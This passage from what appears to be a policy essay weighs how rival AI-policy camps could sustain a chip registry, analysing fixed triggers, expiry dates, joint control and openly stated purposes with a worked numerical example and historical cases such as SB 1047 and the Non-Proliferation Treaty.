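The third row has the most enthusiastic coalition, but it rests on a mistake. The two camps together gain 2 whoever ends up in control (10 − 8 or 6 − 4). In the third row they expect to gain 9 between them, so at least one is too confident.

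Suppose an election then puts the race camp in charge. The slowdown camp expected to gain 5.8 and instead loses 4, so it has a strong reason to seek repeal. Neither camp has changed its ends, and the registry works as designed.

A camp that loses control will be unhappy even if its estimate was right. But if control changes hands often and the slowdown camp holds it about 35% of the time, each camp gains about 1 per term on average and can accept waiting its turn. If the slowdown camp holds it half the time, the race camp loses 1 per term on average and should eventually leave. And if the first camp in charge can use the registry to settle the matter permanently, for instance by winning the race, there are no later terms to average over.

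How much each side loses when the other is in charge depends on the measure. When the American testing office passed from Biden's officials to Trump's, both camps kept supporting tests for weapons and hacking risks, presumably because neither lost much when the other ran the office. The earlier example fits a chip registry or a power to disable chips better than a testing office.

### Triggers fixed in advance

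Changing the payoffs can widen the range of agreement. The law creating the registry could restrict the uses each camp fears most. Officials could share records with Beijing only after Congress approved a treaty, and could use them to shut down foreign data centres only after declaring an emergency. With invented numbers again, the slowdown camp might now gain 8 or lose 2, and the race camp might gain 5 or lose 3. Both would then support the registry at any shared estimate between 0.20 and 0.63, including an even chance.

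A trigger threshold can help by fixing in advance when officials may use a power and what they must do. Fist and colleagues want the government's testing office to draft thresholds for automated AI research, such as an AI finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption, or a run of incidents that together cause a set amount of harm. But passing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources towards safety work, and they do not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines now. The camps would still have to argue about what to do once a threshold was passed.

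Firm thresholds go out of date. Winter and Bullock cite the $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Within months of the bill's passage, DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers, because it can update the definition faster than a legislature can.

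That flexibility returns the choice to whoever runs the agency. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update more easily, and Winter and Bullock think the fixed cost figure was probably added to reassure start-ups. The rigid number may therefore have been one of the concessions needed to win support. A sensible compromise is to let an agency update how it measures a model while the statute fixes what happens when a model passes the threshold.

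A trigger also has to be an event that people can recognise. Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear, dramatic moment when people lose their agency to AI, because each step could feel like a convenience. A threshold works much better for a sudden ability to break encryption than for a gradual loss like this.

### Expiry dates

If a measure lapses after a few years, its supporters have to reopen the argument on a known date. Marsh's proposed committee on AGI would draw members from both houses of Congress, with its own staff and the power to demand testimony and confidential documents from AI companies. It could last two years, and that short term would limit the damage if it did the job badly.

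In the worked example, if a camp can block renewal, halving the registry's life halves both what that camp might gain and what it might lose, so the supporting range stays at 0.29 to 0.43. An expiry date therefore cannot win over a camp that expects to lose, but it limits how much a camp loses by being overconfident.

An expiry date works only if the losing side has some say over renewal. The non-nuclear states had such a say until 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. If the officials in control can renew a measure by themselves, the date has no real effect.

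Expiry is also bad for anything that takes years to build. Experts may not join an office that could close in two years, and a registry with a gap in its records would be much less useful to treaty inspectors. It makes more sense to keep the records and staff and let the powers to deny, disable or share expire.

### Joint control

Joint control addresses the problem in the example most directly, because neither camp has to guess who will win. Marsh suggests that the American registry could later become international, or that each country could check its records against the other's. In the United States, a committee with members from both parties and both houses of Congress would be harder for one camp to take over than an office that answers to the president.

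Sharing control within the executive branch is becoming harder. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed as an independent, bipartisan regulator. So even if a law gave the registry to a balanced board, the board might not stay balanced. Congress could keep some decisions for itself, and federal law could leave states free to act. Winter and Bullock oppose overriding state AI laws before Washington has rules of its own, because Congress rarely passes laws and might leave nothing in their place. They want to preserve options, but strong state laws would also prevent one election from deciding everything.

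Giving every party a veto lets any of them stop a decision, as the nuclear powers can with amendments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and this can cause deadlock. Deadlock is tolerable for a chip registry, because the chips stay registered while the parties argue, but it is dangerous for an emergency power that someone may have to use within hours.

### Open statement of purposes

Supporters could also say openly what they want a measure for. Each side would then know what the other would do with it, and a hidden commercial interest would be easier to spot. A list of purposes in a statute does not achieve this unless it ranks them. The 1977 clean air law did not rank its several purposes, so the regulator could use the one that favoured coal producers against the environmental groups. Lists of permitted and forbidden uses would have helped more.

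Being open about ends can lose votes because, as Matland observed, clear goals tend to cause conflict. It would break up some alliances for a chip registry. But if both camps will stay only as long as they avoid the question of whether China may ever read the records, they have not agreed on a registry that could serve a treaty. They might still agree on a registry used only to catch smugglers, and they could say openly that this is its purpose.

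Leicht recommends an explicit bargain between the tech right and safety advocates. The tech right wants federal law to override state AI rules, and safety advocates want federal rules for frontier models, so one bill could give each side something it wants. Neither would have to adopt the other's view of AI. The halt camp would be harder to include, since no concession on state law would make up for allowing superintelligence.
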